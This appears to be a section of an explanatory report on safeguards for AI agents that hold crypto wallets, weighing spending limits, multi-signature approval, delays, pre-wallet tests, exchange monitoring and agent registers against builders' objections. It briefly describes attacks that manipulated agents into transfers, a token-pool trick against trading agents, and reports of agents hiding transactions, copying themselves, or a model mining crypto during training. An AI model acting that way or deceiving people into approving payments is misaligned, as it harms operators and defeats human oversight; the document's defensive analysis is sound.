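Ownership determines whom victims can sue if safeguards fail to prevent a loss. Marino and Juels suggest most of the safeguards discussed here as research topics in the final part of their paper. Anyone can generate a private key without permission, so nobody can force every agent to use a well-protected wallet. But companies can set conditions for agents that use their services, and governments can impose duties on those companies and on operators they can find.

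| Safeguard | Who could impose it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Operator or wallet company | In use, voluntary |
| Second human signature | Operator or wallet company | In use, voluntary |
| Delayed transfer | Operator, through the wallet's software | Available, voluntary |
| Reversible transfer | Designer of the token | Proposed |
| Stop function in a smart contract | Author of the contract | In some contracts; proposed for contracts that agents write |
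| Test before an agent gets a wallet | Wallet company or government | Proposed |
| Monitoring by exchanges | Exchange or government | EU law requires checks for market abuse; checks aimed at agents are proposed |
| Label on an automated account | Platform or government | California requires disclosure in some cases; otherwise mostly voluntary |
| Disclosure of holdings | Government | EU law requires it in some cases; otherwise mostly voluntary |
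| Identity register | Company or customer that insists on an entry | ERC-8004 is running, voluntary |

### Limits and signatures

A spending limit, like the caps in Coinbase's agent wallets, is a rule outside the model that blocks any payment above a set amount. A limit of one ether a day would have cut aixbt's loss from about $100,000 to less than $2,000. Lobstar Wilde was trying to give away about $320, so a $500 limit would have blocked the accidental transfer. The limit would have had to apply to the dollar value of every token, because a limit on SOL alone would not have covered the memecoins it sent.

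An attacker can get around a limit on single payments by making many small ones, so a daily limit matters too. Someone who has broken into the operator's control panel may raise the limits, and according to aixbt's operator, the thief in that case had broken into one. The power to change the limits therefore needs its own protection. In the Grok theft, the attacker unlocked the wallet's transfer tools just by sending it a token.

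A wallet can require a person to approve any payment the agent proposes. In a two-of-three arrangement, the agent and two people each hold one key, and any two keys can approve a payment, so the agent can't complete a transfer alone. This would probably have stopped the aixbt and Grok thefts and the Lobstar accident, since each involved a payment that an attentive person would have questioned.

Human approval is a weak safeguard when requests are frequent, because someone who approves 50 small tips a day will soon stop reading them. Marino and Juels want research into how an agent might deceive people into approving payments automatically. Asking for confirmation also slows an agent down, and in tests by Patlan and colleagues it left many of GPT-4o's tasks unfinished. A sensible compromise is to require a person's signature only above a certain amount. Marino and Juels would also accept a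 more trusted agent as the second signer, but if it runs on the same model and reads the same text, the same trick may fool both.

One person could also hold all three keys, in which case the signatures would protect against a fooled model but not against that person.

Marino and Juels suggest a further check by companies that can already freeze funds, such as stablecoin issuers. An issuer could demand proof that a human had approved an unusual payment, perhaps through a fingerprint or face scan on a phone. This would not have helped in the three cases above, because the agents lost ether, DRB and LOBSTAR, which nobody can freeze.

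### Delays, reversals and stop functions

A delay holds a payment for a fixed time, during which the operator can cancel it. The aixbt theft happened at 2 a.m. UTC, and the man who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them within about fifteen minutes. A delay of 24 hours would have given both operators time to cancel the payments. It would also make memecoin trading impossible, since prices can double or collapse within an hour.

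An operator could exempt trades from the delay, but an attacker could then steal through a trade. The attacker would create a worthless token, put some in a liquidity pool, trick the agent into buying it and take the agent's money out of the pool. To prevent this, the operator would have to restrict the agent to an approved list of tokens, which would rule out most of what memecoin agents do.

Reversing a payment after it arrives is harder. Somebody has to decide which claims of theft are true, and buyers whose tokens have fallen in price have a reason to invent one. The recipient may also have sold the tokens by then. Before Pash could have complained, strangers had bought the LOBSTAR from the pool, and taking it back would have punished them for a mistake they had no part in. A reversible token would have to stop recipients from selling until the complaint period ended, which amounts to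 another delay.

A stop function lets a chosen address pause a smart contract. Marino and Juels have in mind contracts that agents write, such as the pyramid scheme in their example. A stop function would not have prevented any of the losses in the known cases, because none of them came from a contract that an agent had written. Developers of agent toolkits could add a stop function to every contract by default, but anyone running open-source software can remove it. A token's creator could also abuse the function by letting people buy, pausing all sales except their own, and cashing out.

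### Tests before the wallet

Marino and Juels want developers to test agents before giving them access to crypto. The tests would measure whether an agent tends to create fraudulent contracts, hide its transactions or buy things on criminal markets, and whether having money makes it more likely to copy itself. They also want tests for agents that nobody plans to give a wallet, since an agent may learn to use one on its own. The best argument for testing these agents too is ROME, the Alibaba model that started mining crypto during training.

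Testing an agent can cost very little. Patlan and colleagues exposed a weakness in their ElizaOS agent with a single request for, at most, a few dollars' worth of ether. Any operator could run the same test before funding an agent with $50,000. The Lobstar accident would have been harder to anticipate because it followed a crash at a particular moment. A tester would have had to interrupt the agent, restart it and check whether it still had an accurate record of its holdings.

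A wallet company could require such tests from its customers, though no law seems to require them yet. An operator who dislikes the requirement can use another wallet. Even a fair test result applies only to the version tested. The operator can change the character file the next day, and an agent that learns from strangers' messages changes without anyone editing it.

### What exchanges can see

Exchanges already watch for stolen funds, and EU law requires businesses that handle token trades to look for market abuse. Marino and Juels suggest extending this monitoring to agents. Exchanges would watch the addresses of known agents and check other addresses for patterns, or "signatures", that suggest software is making the transactions.

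Watching known addresses is fairly easy and could help an exchange freeze stolen tokens when a thief tries to sell them. Finding unknown agents is much harder, as Hodge's rough tests on x402 payments showed. An exchange that froze every account resembling an agent would also freeze the accounts of many people running simple scripts.

Thieves can also trade through smart contracts to avoid exchanges that run checks. To catch an operator who buys before the agent posts, an exchange would have to compare trades with posts and know which customer runs the agent.

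### Labels, holdings and registers

X lets the owner of an automated account display a label showing that software writes the posts and identifying the account of the person behind it. A California law in force since 2019 bans using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them goods or services, although a court would have to decide whether a memecoin is a good or service. The EU's AI Act includes a broader duty, due to apply from August 2026, to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

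Labels marking accounts as automated would have helped on Moltbook or X if people had mistaken a network of bots for human enthusiasts, but they would have done little for buyers of GOAT, who knew Truth Terminal was a bot and liked it for that reason. The more likely deception around agent tokens is a person posing as an AI, as traders suspected when they noticed the spelling mistake. An "automated" label would make that deception more convincing, unless something like sealed hardware supported the label.

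Disclosing holdings addresses the conflict of interest more directly. On 21 October 2024 Ayrey disclosed his own GOAT holdings, said he had not traded any, and promised not to trade on what he knew about the project. That was more than many promoters do, but it came eleven days after the endorsement, when GOAT was already worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A one-sentence disclosure in each post would have informed buyers while they were deciding whether to buy. EU law now effectively requires such a disclosure from people who profit from praising a token they have bought. An operator can evade the rule by using a wallet that nobody connects with them, so it mainly restrains operators who are willing to comply or whom investigators can trace.

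ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard that Marino and Juels describe as a "trust layer" for agents. It went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026 and has three public registers. The first gives each agent a numbered entry that links to its description and addresses. The second collects feedback from people and programs that have dealt with the agent. The third records the results of independent checks, such as a certificate from sealed hardware.

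A register entry listing Truth Terminal's real wallets and recording that it had issued no token could have corrected the story that the bot had created GOAT. It could also help buyers recognise impostors. It wouldn't have stopped any of the thefts, because the register records who an agent is but doesn't control its payments.

Registration proves little about the person behind an agent. Nobody has to give a legal name, and someone with 88 agents, the average per person on Moltbook, can register them all and have them praise one another. Each entry is a token that its owner can sell, so a fraudster could buy one with a good reputation. The register would be more useful if exchanges or wallet companies accepted only agents whose operators had privately proved their identity, but that would bring back the gatekeepers that many blockchain developers set out to avoid.

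### The builders' case

Those developers object on principle to heavy controls. The Ethereum Foundation (2026), which supports the network's development, describes Ethereum as the product of "a dream for freedom" and says people lacked the means of "self-sovereign computation", meaning computing that nobody else controls. If every agent needed a licence, an approved wallet and a human signature, a large company could comply easily, but an artist working alone in Wellington probably could not.

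Ayrey makes a different argument, that open experiments show people what models can do. He told Agnew that companies train models to play a helpful assistant, and that people are so used to this role that they don't realise how much more the models can do. Truth Terminal showed some of this to a large audience when the money involved was small by the standards of financial markets. He also thinks that the text people publish now shapes future models, so he wants many people to publish varied and hopeful material. He is optimistic, but he acknowledged in the same interview that people were making a lot of money from the output of what was "basically a baby".

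A strict rule would also have prevented some informative work. TEE_HEE's builders wanted to see whether software could hold its own passwords for a week, and requiring a human signature would have made that test impossible. Marino and Juels are much more worried about agents than the builders are, but they still warn against excessive controls. They want their safeguards to apply only to agents, partly because the blockchain community would reject broader ones.

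The case for safeguards is stronger for experiments than for treasuries. OpenLife revealed a good deal about self-funding agents on very small budgets. An agent with a small spending limit can still post, trade and fail in informative ways, and its operator can require a second signature on transactions once strangers have made it wealthy. Disclosing who owns the promoted token is easy and doesn't change the agent's behaviour. It protects buyers, who lose money when the experiment goes wrong and usually have no say in how the operator runs it.
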